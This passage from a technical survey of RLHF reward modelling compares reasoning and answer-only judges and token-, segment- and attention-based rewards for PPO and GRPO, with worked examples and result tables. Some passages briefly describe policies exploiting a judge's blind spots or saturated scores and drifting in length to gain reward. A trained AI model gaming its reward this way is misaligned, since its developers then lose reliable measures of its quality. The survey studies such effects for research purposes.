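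| Training of reasoning judges | Gold reasoning and scores, then GRPO | GRPO on gold verdicts | No reasoning judges |
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, answer-only | Answer key |
| Judges with the best policies | Reasoning, if distilled | Usually answer-only | Those with a higher AUC |

How the reasoning judges were trained probably explains part of the conflict. Those in the creative-writing study were trained only with GRPO, and Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges trained that way also led to a collapse. Neither study shows that a judge trained this way is clearly better for the policy than an answer-only judge. The studies also differ in optimiser and domain, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

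In both studies, the winning judges worked the same way as the gold evaluator. A gold evaluator may favour judges of its own format because it has the same blind spots. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither paper tests it.

| Response | True quality | Score from reasoning evaluators | Score from answer-only evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Flawed answer A | 2 | 9 | 2 |
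| Flawed answer B | 2 | 2 | 9 |

In a hypothetical case, a policy trained with a reasoning judge learns to write answer A, and one trained with an answer-only judge learns to write answer B. A gold evaluator that reasons would score the two policies 9 and 2, while an answer-only evaluator would score them 2 and 9. Each evaluator would give a much higher score to the policy trained with its own type of judge, although the two policies are equally bad. The ensembles of Coste and colleagues had a similar advantage because they learned from the gold evaluator's labels.

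A shared format is not enough. Liu and colleagues' GRPO-only judges reasoned before scoring, as the gold evaluator did, and still failed. If the inference is right, the judge and the gold evaluator must also have learned similar weaknesses, which distillation would encourage. In the creative-writing study, a shared model family could have had the same effect. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar stories. They propose comparing the gold evaluator with the Qwen3-32B model it came from on stories from early and late in training.

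A more direct test would be to train two gold evaluators on the same human labels, one to reason before rating and the other to rate immediately, and have both rate the same policies. If they rated different policies highest, people would have to judge which policy was better. In mathematics, answers could be checked against a key instead, so repeating Wang's experiment with reasoning judges would avoid the problem.

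### PPO with a score computed from a critique

The reasoning judges in these experiments write their scores or verdicts as text, whereas a critique-augmented reward model such as CLoud has a separate scoring layer. Most of the published evidence for that design comes from fixed test sets, as in the work of Ye and colleagues, and from best-of-N, as with CLoud and Critic-RM. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of examples even to assess how well their reward model could guide later training. It is hard to find a published PPO comparison between a reward model of this kind and a scalar one trained on the same preferences.

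The GRPO results may not carry over to PPO, partly because GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt. Liu and colleagues set the reward to the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, rather than the most likely score. If the judge gives 7 a 60% probability and 8 a 40% probability, the reward is 7.4. This preserves small differences between responses even when a judge rates nearly everything a 9.

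GRPO rescales rewards within each prompt, so if the responses to a prompt split evenly between two scores, a gap between 8.98 and 9.00 counts as much as one between 3 and 9. PPO does not rescale prompt by prompt, so it might exploit a nearly saturated judge more slowly while other prompts still have larger gaps.

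## Can a reward model be taught which words are good or bad?

Labels on words or phrases can teach a reward model to locate errors. In studies from 2023 to 2026, policies trained on these localised rewards usually did better than policies trained on one score per response. It is less clear whether localisation caused the improvement, because most of the studies also changed the training data or the source of the judgements. Two of the studies that tested token rewards separately found differences of less than a point, while two others found large gains.

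### Errors marked by hand

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) paid workers to mark the faulty parts of a language model's answers to ambiguous factual questions. The workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent or unsupported by the supplied reference passages. They also noted whether the answer left out information.

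Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentence or clause contained it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained separate reward models to judge the relevance of each clause, the accuracy of each sentence and the completeness of the whole answer. The relevance and accuracy models give +1 to a segment with no error and −1 to a segment with one, and PPO receives this reward at the segment's last token.

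The rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness had weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose an answer consists of two relevant one-clause sentences, only the first of which is false, and gets a completeness score of 0.4. The last token of the false sentence receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the last token of the answer receives 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.92.

For comparison, the same workers ranked whole answers, and Wu and colleagues ran PPO with a single reward model trained on those rankings. On 200 test questions, workers found fewer errors of both kinds in the answers from the policy with localised rewards. They rated its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its answer overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, but this difference of 61 answers to 49 could easily be chance.

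The reward models also differed in accuracy. The one trained on overall preferences ranked only 57.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70.9% for the completeness model. More precise questions may have produced better labels, regardless of where PPO placed the reward.

A second experiment, on toxic language, separates the two explanations better because both kinds of reward came from the same toxicity detector. One GPT-2 policy received a reward for low toxicity at the end of each response. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence had lowered the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-response reward, apart from a constant, so the two differ only in timing. The average toxicity of the worst of four responses was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, though a longer run might have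 narrowed the gap.

Marking errors and ranking answers each took workers about six minutes per question, compared with about 15 for writing a good answer. Workers also agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better. The extra work is in designing suitable error categories for each task and balancing their rewards. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and copied heavily from the reference passages.

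### From a correction to a reward vector

A language model can supply word-level labels without human annotators by correcting a response. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took the less preferred response from each pair in an existing dataset and asked Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, to improve it while leaving most of it unchanged. The edited version became the chosen response, y⁺, and the original the rejected one, y⁻.

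Their reward model gives every token t a reward rₜ, and the score of a response of T tokens is the average:

R(y) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T

Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)). The two responses differ only where Claude 2 made a change, so the loss acts mainly on those tokens, even though no label specifies the right reward for any individual token.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia, and when was it founded?" and the response is "The capital is Sydney, founded in 1913." The editor replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra". If each word counts as one token, both versions have seven. The reward model scores each token using only the text up to that point, so the three words before the edit get the same rewards in both versions and cancel out. Xu and colleagues assume that the unchanged words after the edit also keep their rewards. The difference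 between the two scores is then

(r(Canberra) − r(Sydney))/7

Training raises the reward for "Canberra" and lowers the reward for "Sydney". Suppose they reach 3.5 and −3.5, which puts the two scores 1.0 apart. If the policy later writes the sentence about Sydney, PPO receives one of these reward vectors, before any KL penalty:

| | The | capital | is | Sydney | founded | in | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
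| One score per response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Token rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

However, the reward model was trained on average token rewards, while PPO sums them. Adding 1 to every token's reward would raise both averages by 1 and leave the training loss unchanged, but it would raise the total reward by 7 for this sentence and by 100 for a 100-token response. The training loss therefore doesn't determine whether the policy gets more reward for writing longer responses.

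Insertions cause a further problem. If the edited version is longer, the rewards of the shared tokens no longer cancel, and their sum enters the difference multiplied by

1/T⁺ − 1/T⁻

where T⁺ and T⁻ are the lengths of the edited and original versions. This factor is negative, so training lowers the rewards of words that the editor left alone. In one published example, Claude 2 changed "fake" to "artificially generated" in an explanation of a machine-learning method, then added a whole sentence at the end.

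Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B policies with PPO and used a Claude model to compare the policies' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training of the reward model | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| Original pairs, one score per response | 46.5% |
| Edited pairs, one score per response | 51.2% |
| Edited pairs, token rewards | 51.6% |

Each figure has an error margin of 1.8 points. The edited pairs account for 4.7 of the 5.1 points gained, and the 0.4 points from token rewards are well within the margin. Since Claude models both wrote the edits and judged the answers, some of the gain may reflect a preference for Claude's style. PPO with token rewards reached its best result in two hours, while PPO on the original pairs took four, but the edited data could also explain the faster training.

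### Rewarding tokens by the confidence of a classifier

*TLCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) gives each token an explicit label. GPT-4 reads both responses in a human-labelled pair and rewrites the rejected one with as few changes as possible. An algorithm then finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the rewrite. Words that GPT-4 deleted or replaced are negative examples, with a target of 0. Words it inserted or used as replacements are positive examples, with a target of 1. Words it kept have a target of 0.5.

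A classifier learns to predict these targets from the prompt and the text so far. If its output for a token is D, the token's reward is 2D − 1. Suppose that in a given context a token is positive with probability p₊, negative with probability p₋, and otherwise neutral. The output that minimises the classifier's loss is p₊ + ½(1 − p₊ − p₋), which makes the reward

2D − 1 = p₊ − p₋

A word that GPT-4 deletes 30% of the time and otherwise keeps therefore gets −0.3. In the example, "Sydney" gets close to −1 because GPT-4 would almost always replace it. The neutral target also sets the zero point, which Xu and colleagues' loss leaves undetermined.

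Yoon and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B policies on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Reward used in PPO | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 3.90 |
| One score per response, human-labelled pairs | 4.68 |
| One score per response, originals and GPT-4 rewrites | 4.21 |
| Token rewards fixed at +1, 0 or −1 | 4.89 |
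| Token rewards from the classifier's confidence | 5.04 |

Here the edited pairs did harm when the reward model gave one score per response, but in Xu and colleagues' experiment they produced nearly all of the gain. The datasets, editors and judges all differed, so it is hard to tell why the results disagree. The table does show a large benefit from token rewards. With the same GPT-4 rewrites, the policy was 0.83 points better when the reward model scored tokens instead of whole responses.

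GPT-4 was also the MT-Bench judge, but a bias toward its own edits cannot easily explain a difference between two policies that were both trained on those edits. The policy trained with the classifier's confidence also did well with human annotators, receiving 45% of the votes when five of them chose the best of four policies' answers to 100 prompts. It scored 4.13 on the ordinary whole-response reward model, nearly as high as the 4.28 of the policy trained to maximise that score.

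Yoon and colleagues then removed either the negative or the positive rewards. With only positive rewards, the policy wrote longer responses, which earned more reward, and with only negative rewards it wrote shorter ones, which incurred fewer penalties. The KL divergence rose sharply in both cases.

### Probabilities from a model that rewrites solutions

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) derives rewards from a model trained to correct faulty solutions. Claude 2 first located the earliest wrong step in each of many faulty solutions and corrected the solution with few changes. A smaller model learned to do the same and became the reward model.

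During training, this model reads the problem, the correct solution and the policy's attempt. For each token in the attempt, it estimates the probability that the token would appear in a corrected version, and the reward is that probability minus 0.5. Chen and colleagues limit the reward to between −0.1 and 0 in a wrong solution, and to between 0 and 0.5 in a correct one. If a wrong solution gives 17 × 24 as 418, the rewriting model might assign "418" a probability of 0.02. Its reward would be −0.48 before the limit and −0.1 after it, while the correct steps around it would get zero. Chen and colleagues train the policy with a variant of PPO, adding a loss that trains it to imitate the corrected solutions.

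At 13 billion parameters, the policy averaged 68.6% on question answering and 44.3% on maths, compared with 64.6% and 40.9% for PPO with one reward per response. The token rewards contributed little to this improvement. Without them, accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points on each of four tests, and rose slightly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When Chen and colleagues removed the imitation loss and kept the token rewards, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 58.2% to 7.4%. The policy seems to have learned much more from imitating whole corrected solutions than from small penalties on wrong tokens.

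### Critiques that mark the words

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) combines critiques with token-level rewards. It asks a language model to pick out the good and bad passages in a response, and gives every token in them a reward of +1 or −1, multiplied by a small weight. PPO adds these rewards to the usual one at the end of the response. CLoud and Critic-RM instead turn a critique into a single score.

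In the experiment on writing with a positive tone, the weight was 0.2. If a response gets a final reward of −2, and the critique marks five negative tokens and two positive ones, each negative token receives −0.2 and each positive one +0.2, for a total of −2.6. The critique model needs no training, only a description of the task and usually three examples. It also receives the final reward as input, which helps keep its marks consistent with that reward.

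| Policy and critique model | Measure | PPO | PPO with critique rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, GPT-3.5 | Positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, GPT-3.5 | Prompts with a toxic response in 25 attempts | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, itself | Prompts with a toxic response in 25 attempts | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, GPT-3.5 | Reward-model score for summaries | 3.25 | 3.88 |

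The last row is weak evidence, because the same reward model supplied the final reward during training. But human raters judged 200 of the summaries and scored the policy with critique rewards higher on coverage, coherence and factual accuracy. In the toxicity experiment with Llama 2, the policy trained with critiques did better than one trained with ordinary PPO for the same amount of computation.

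Cao and colleagues also assigned the extra rewards to random tokens, at about the same rate as the critique model did, and found no benefit. The critique's judgements therefore mattered, but this doesn't quite prove that their position in the text did, because the number of bad passages also gives information about the whole response. A stricter control would add up the critique's marks and give the total as a single reward at the last token.

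Tone and toxicity are also unusually easy to locate in a text, since a single word can make a sentence toxic. Cao and colleagues warn that the critique model cannot be too small, and that its task gets harder as the policy improves. They kept the critique model frozen throughout training.

### Checking claims against documents

More recent work addresses factual errors in answers based on supplied documents. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, only 2.8% of the tokens in a financial answer were unsupported. A single low reward for such an answer also penalises the other 97%.

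BALTO's token labels come from a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that extracts each factual claim from the finished answer and checks it against the documents. If a claim is false, the model narrows the error down to as few tokens as possible. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it might mark only "11.4%".

BALTO uses a form of GRPO, not PPO, and sets each token's advantage directly. Erroneous tokens get −1, and tokens in supported claims get N⁻/N⁺, where N⁻ and N⁺ are the numbers of erroneous and supported tokens. All other tokens get zero. With three erroneous tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.05, so the advantages in the answer add up to zero. Li and colleagues intend this balance to move probability from false claims to true ones without encouraging the policy to shorten or pad its answers. An answer with no errors produces no update.

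The table compares BALTO with GRPO whose only reward is the share of correct claims. Faithfulness is the percentage of answers without unsupported claims. Informativeness compares each answer's content with that of the untrained policy, which is set at 100%.

| Policy | Training | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | FinLLM-Eval, faithful | FinLLM-Eval, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
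| Qwen3-8B | None | 40.4 | 100 | 34.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 62.2 | 100 | 57.1 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 93.1 | 50.9 | 78.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | BALTO | 94.0 | 56.7 | 88.7 | 42.1 |

BALTO gives the most faithful answers in every setting, but the policies still lose a good deal of content. Li and colleagues multiply the percentages for faithfulness and content to get an overall score. For the smaller policy, training lowers this score from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. These drops may overstate the harm, since some of the lost content was presumably false.

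A third benchmark, ConFiQA, has reference answers that a simple rule can check, so its scoring does not depend on the model that supplied the token labels. The 8-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on it was 70.6% before training, 74.4% after training with GRPO and 80.2% with BALTO.

Li and colleagues also varied how precisely BALTO located the errors. When it penalised every token in a false claim instead of only the erroneous ones, faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval fell from 92.5% to 82.4% and informativeness from 57.9% to 46.8%. The data, optimiser and checking model stayed the same, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a token reward's position matters.

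False alarms may be a serious weakness. Relabelling 20% of supported tokens as erroneous lowered faithfulness to 76.5%, while overlooking 20% of erroneous tokens lowered it only to 87.5%. But the comparison is uneven because erroneous tokens are rare, so the second change affects far fewer labels. In a human check of 90 samples, 81.3% of the claims the model had flagged were unsupported, and the rest were false alarms.

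### Errors that sit on no single word

Suppose the policy answers the question about Australia with "The capital is Canberra" and leaves out the date. An editor would add "founded in 1913". Yoon and colleagues' rules label the added words in the rewrite as positive and every word of the original as neutral, because the editor kept them all. The policy can still earn more by including the date, but no word in the incomplete answer is penalized. BALTO has no signal for missing facts, which may be one reason its policies lose content. Wu and colleagues handled omissions by scoring the completeness of the whole answer, which returns to a single reward at the end.

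Some errors come from how words combine. "Sydney was founded in 1913" is false, but an editor could correct it by changing the city to Canberra or the year to 1788. The editor's choice determines which word is labelled bad. In the worked example, "1913" was labelled neutral, although it was the wrong year for Sydney and became correct only because the editor changed an earlier word.

A word's quality can also depend on what comes after it. "Many people think it is Sydney" is a good start if the next words are "but it is Canberra", and a bad one if they are "and they are right". GPT-4 has the whole response when it makes its edits, but Yoon and colleagues' classifier has only the text so far, so it has to give "Sydney" the same reward in both cases. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out a similar limit for a reward model that learns to score partial responses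 without token labels. Its score reflects how the response is likely to turn out, not how good the text is so far. The reward models of Wu and colleagues and the checking model in BALTO avoid this problem because they process the finished response before scoring its parts.

None of these methods can reliably penalise an error that its labeller does not recognise. Yoon and colleagues' classifier predicted token labels with 81.4% accuracy, but those labels came from GPT-4, not from people. If GPT-4 leaves an invented study in its rewrite, the classifier learns to label the citation as neutral, and its rewards do not train the policy to remove it. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by showing the reward model a correct solution, and BALTO by supplying documents. Advice, fiction and open-ended conversation often have no such reference, so the labels can be only as good as the editor's judgement.

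## Can token rewards be derived from whole-response preferences?

Researchers can derive a reward for every token from comparisons of whole responses, without anyone marking individual words as good or bad. They have done this using a reward model's attention, a policy trained with DPO, token scores that average to a response score, and predictions of the final score made partway through a response. In PPO experiments, spreading the reward over the response usually produced a better policy than giving one reward at the end. Predicting the final score has so far made PPO more efficient but has not improved the trained policy.

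None of these methods adds information about what people prefer, so the token rewards can repeat any mistake in the labels.

### Splitting the score by attention

When a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes a token, it combines information from that token and the ones before it. Attention weights set how much each token contributes, and they add up to one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights as a guide to which tokens determined the score. They take the weights at the final token in the reward model's last layer, average them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescale them so that the weights αₜ of the response's tokens add up to one. The reward for token t is then

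w·αₜ·r(x, y), plus (1 − w)·r(x, y) if t is the last token

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score moves away from the end. Whatever the value of w, the token rewards add up to r(x, y). The reward model computes the attention weights anyway, so the method takes almost no extra computation. However, the reward model and the policy must divide text into tokens in the same way.

Suppose the reward model scores "The capital is Sydney, founded in 1913" at −0.5, with half of its attention on "Sydney" and a fifth on "1913". With w = 1, "Sydney" receives −0.25, "1913" receives −0.10, and the other five words share −0.15.

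Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the whole response's score. An invented date in an otherwise good response therefore gets a positive reward, and a large one if its attention weight is high. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats good and bad parts alike. The sign also depends on the zero point of the scores, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 5 to every score would raise the score of the sentence about Sydney to 4.5 and the reward for "Sydney" to +2.25. PPO could still learn that "Canberra" is better, because it compares a token's results with the value model's prediction, but it would depend heavily on that prediction being accurate.

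Chan and colleagues tested the method with PPO on three tasks, keeping each response's total reward the same and changing only how they distributed it among its tokens. The table gives the average score of the policy's responses during training, which reflects both how fast the policy learned and the level it reached. For film reviews, the score came from a sentiment classifier rather than a model of human preferences.

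| Task | Policy | One reward at the end | Score spread evenly | Score split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Splitting the score by attention clearly beat a single reward on film reviews and dialogue, but the difference on summaries was within the margin of error. On film reviews, the split-reward policy reached the single-reward policy's highest score in fewer than half as many steps. It also scored higher at almost every KL divergence from the reference policy.

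Training with a single reward per response became unreliable as responses got longer. When Chan and colleagues raised the required length of a review from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, many single-reward runs found a good policy and then lost it. Runs that spread the reward across tokens, whether by attention or evenly, stayed stable. The researchers did not search for the best settings, so different settings might have saved some of the failed runs.

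In an AlpacaEval comparison, the judge preferred the dialogue policy trained with attention-based rewards to the one trained with a single reward in 69% of cases. The comparison did not include the policy trained on evenly spread rewards, which achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain in average score. Most of the improvement in dialogue may therefore come from giving rewards earlier rather than from using attention to identify the right words.

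A method that raises the score faster could also over-optimise sooner. Chan and colleagues saw no sign of this, but say they did not explore it fully. *RED* (2024) redistributes the score in another way and reports consistent gains over a single reward per response, with both PPO and RLOO.

### The token rewards in a DPO policy

A policy trained with DPO also contains a reward for every token. The formula for the optimal policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, gives the reward when rearranged:

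r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The first part of the formula is therefore the sum, over all tokens, of

β log(π*(yₕ)/π_ref(yₕ))

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. DPO trains a policy, π_dpo, that approximates π*. Putting π_dpo in place of π* gives each token a reward, and computing it takes one pass through each of the two language models.

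Suppose that after "The capital is" the reference policy gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 each, while the DPO policy gives them 0.80 and 0.05. With β = 0.1, "Canberra" gets a reward of 0.07 and "Sydney" gets −0.21. A token with the same probability under both policies gets a reward of zero. Unlike rewards based on attention, these rewards can be positive for some tokens and negative for others in the same response.

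Zhong and colleagues show that when the policy is optimal, such a reward equals the token's own reward plus the change the token makes to the expected future reward, after subtracting the KL penalty. If people judge only whole responses, most tokens have no reward of their own, so the derived reward for an early token is the amount by which it raises or lowers that expected future reward.

Their method, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), gives these rewards to PPO:

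reward at h = β₁ log(π_dpo(yₕ)/π_ref(yₕ)) − β₂ log(π(yₕ)/π_ref(yₕ)), plus r(x, y) if h = H

The second term is the usual KL penalty, and r(x, y) is a final score from an ordinary scalar reward model with a billion parameters. Without that score, and with β₁ equal to β₂, PPO could at best reproduce the DPO policy. Zhong and colleagues add the score to prevent extremely long or short responses.

They trained Llama 3 8B policies on UltraFeedback, starting from a model with only supervised training. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length and the Arena-Hard scores for style.

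| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO, one score from an 8B reward model | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, with rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, with all rewards moved to the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, with the total reset to the 1B reward model's score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

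RTO beats ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. Its lead over methods without PPO varies more. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy, scored 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2 but only 14.5 on Arena-Hard.

The last three rows help explain the gain. Moving all of RTO's rewards to the last token leaves each response's total unchanged, yet the policy loses 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. This shows that the position of the rewards matters, not just their sum. The experiments by Cao and colleagues with critique-based token rewards lacked this control.

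For the last row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards from the final token's reward. The total then equalled the small reward model's score, and the DPO policy affected only how the reward was distributed across tokens. The trained policy did about as well as with full RTO. The DPO policy seems to be useful mainly for distributing the reward, while an ordinary reward model can judge the response as a whole.

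RTO also matched ordinary PPO's results with about an eighth of the data, and kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off. Zhong and colleagues prove an idealised version of this advantage. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of H tokens, finding the best response from whole-response rewards can require trying all Aᴴ responses. Exact token rewards allow a search to rule out every response that shares a bad opening. For a two-token vocabulary, three-token responses and a best response whose probability is at least one half, four trials suffice instead of eight. The proof assumes that each token's reward is the log of its probability under an ideal policy, so it does not establish how much less data is needed when the rewards come from an imperfect DPO policy.

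### Learning scores that average to a preference

A developer can also train token rewards directly on ordinary preference pairs. Yang and colleagues did this in 2023 by combining the token rewards in each response into a single score and applying a preference loss to that score. Xu and colleagues used the same idea on pairs that differed only in a few edited words. In ordinary pairs, the two responses may share few words, so the reward model has to learn which words matter from patterns across many pairs.

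Some of the same researchers later concluded that tokens are too small a unit for assigning rewards. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, point out that many tokens are fragments such as "cod" or "redd", whose contribution depends on the letters that follow. A reward model that reads left to right must score a fragment before it reaches the rest of the word. In their examples, a token-level reward model gave high rewards to only some of the letters in words such as "Truths" and "meditation". It also kept giving high rewards to tokens in a sentence about earthquakes as the policy repeated that sentence.

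Yin and colleagues therefore divide each response into segments. A new segment begins where the next token is hard to predict, which they measure by the entropy of the starting model's predictions,

−Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. The threshold was 1.75, which in nats is the entropy of an even choice between nearly six tokens. Once a response has reached "bristlecone", for instance, "pines" is easy to predict and would normally belong to the same segment.

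The reward model gives each segment a reward rₜ, and the score of a response with T segments is the average:

e(x, y) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these averages. Yin and colleagues chose an average after seeing that the preferred responses in their data tended to contain more key phrases. In one pair about the longest-living trees, the preferred answer named bristlecone pines and gave their age, while the other discussed climate and soil in general terms. An average might suit other tasks less well. If one dangerous instruction makes a whole answer unacceptable, averaging it with twenty harmless segments would dilute its effect.

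PPO adds the segment rewards up instead of averaging them, so, as with Xu and colleagues' token rewards, the training loss does not settle whether longer responses earn more. Yin and colleagues rescale the rewards to account for where each segment occurs. For a segment at relative position p in the response (0.5 is halfway), the rescaled reward is

(rₜ − Mean(p))/Std(p)

Mean(p) and Std(p) are linear functions of log p, fitted to the rewards of segments in a calibration dataset. Each token then receives an equal share of its segment's reward.

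The table shows PPO results for three small policies. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 score, corrected for length, followed by the Arena-Hard score, which is not corrected for style.

| Reward in PPO | Phi3-mini Instruct | Phi3.1-mini, supervised training only | Llama 3 8B, supervised training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 18.89, 25.1 | 14.93, 14.5 | 16.31, 10.4 |
| One per response | 27.05, 31.3 | 19.39, 19.5 | 21.20, 18.7 |
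| One per token | 27.82, 27.2 | 22.48, 23.2 | 23.84, 26.0 |
| One per segment | 31.05, 34.0 | 26.19, 28.5 | 25.11, 30.4 |

Token rewards beat a single reward in five of the six comparisons, and segment rewards were best in all six. The segment policies produced longer answers than the token policies on AlpacaEval 2, by about 30% for Llama 3, so some of their lead on Arena-Hard may be due to length. The segment policy's 1.3-point lead over the token policy on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 could be noise.

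Two further runs with Phi3-mini separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of when its rewards are given. In the first, an ordinary reward model scored each segment. The policy's AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 14.39, below its starting point, and its answers shrank to less than half their original length. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training leaves the reward model's outputs before the end marker practically meaningless. In the second, the segment-level reward model gave only its average score, as a single reward at the end of the response. The policy scored 27.15, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. The segment-level model therefore doesn't seem to judge whole responses better, and its advantage depends on giving rewards during the response.

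The advantage also depends on careful scaling. With no rescaling, or with one mean and standard deviation for all positions, the Phi3-mini policy scored between 17 and 20 on AlpacaEval 2, well below the policy trained on a single reward. Results also depended on how a segment's reward was divided among its tokens. Repeating the full reward on every token produced short answers and an Arena-Hard score of only 23.0. Compared with an even split, giving the full reward to a single token made answers 18% longer and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 25.98, but raised the Arena-Hard score to 39.1, the highest of any version.

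### How large should a segment be?

Larger segments hide differences between tokens, while smaller ones produce more rewards, each with its own error. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, express this trade-off as a total error. If a response has K segments, token t has true reward rₜ, and segment k has reward Rₖ, the error is

Σₖ Σ_{t in k} (rₜ − Rₖ)² + c²K

where c² is the variance of the random noise in one segment's reward. Take the sentence about Sydney again, with a true reward of −3.5 for "Sydney" and zero for the other six words, and let c² be 1. If the whole sentence is one segment with a reward of −0.5, the error is 10.5 + 1 = 11.5. Seven one-word segments give an error of 0 + 7 = 7. Three segments, with "Sydney" alone in the middle, give 0 + 3 = 3. The formula assumes that a long segment's reward is no noisier than a short one's.

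Yin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. An entropy threshold of 1.5, which produces shorter segments, led to a much weaker policy than thresholds between 1.75 and 2.25, where segments averaged 10 to 22 tokens. Splitting at punctuation did not reliably help. For Phi3-mini, it gave a slightly higher Arena-Hard score than a single reward but a lower AlpacaEval 2 score.

Li and colleagues start a new segment wherever the token reward changes sharply. During training, they ignore any segment whose reward has the opposite sign to the whole response's. An invented date in a good answer then gets neither a penalty nor the reward that attention-based splitting would give it. In tests with PPO, online DPO and rejection sampling (training on the best of several samples), the method typically raised win rates by about 10%. The reward model was trained partly on PRM800K, which labels individual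 steps of maths solutions, so this result does not come from whole-response preferences alone.

### Predicting the final score from a partial response

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, trains the reward model so that its output at any token estimates the score of the finished response. Writing y₁…ₖ for the first k tokens, the goal is

r(x, y₁…ₖ) = E[r(x, y) | x, y₁…ₖ]

Suppose that, in the training data, 70% of the responses beginning "The capital is" score 2 and 30% score −1. The output at "is" should then be the average, 1.1. If "Canberra" always leads to 2 and "Sydney" to −1, the output should rise by 0.9 at "Canberra" or fall by 2.1 at "Sydney". These changes could serve as token rewards, and they add up to the final score if the starting value is zero.

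Nikulkov adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

lookahead consistency: Σₖ (r(x, y₁…ₖ) − r(x, y))²

smoothness: Σₖ (r(x, y₁…ₖ₋₁) − r(x, y₁…ₖ))²

The mean of a set of outcomes has the smallest average squared distance from them, so lookahead consistency pulls the output at "is" towards the average final score, 1.1. Smoothness pulls it towards the average output at the next token, which is also 1.1 once the outputs at "Canberra" and "Sydney" are correct.

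Both terms correspond to standard ways of training a value model. Lookahead consistency, like Monte Carlo learning, compares each prediction with the final outcome. Smoothness, like temporal-difference learning, compares each prediction with the next one, so information from the end of a response spreads backwards step by step. The only difference is that the reward model's own final score replaces an observed reward.

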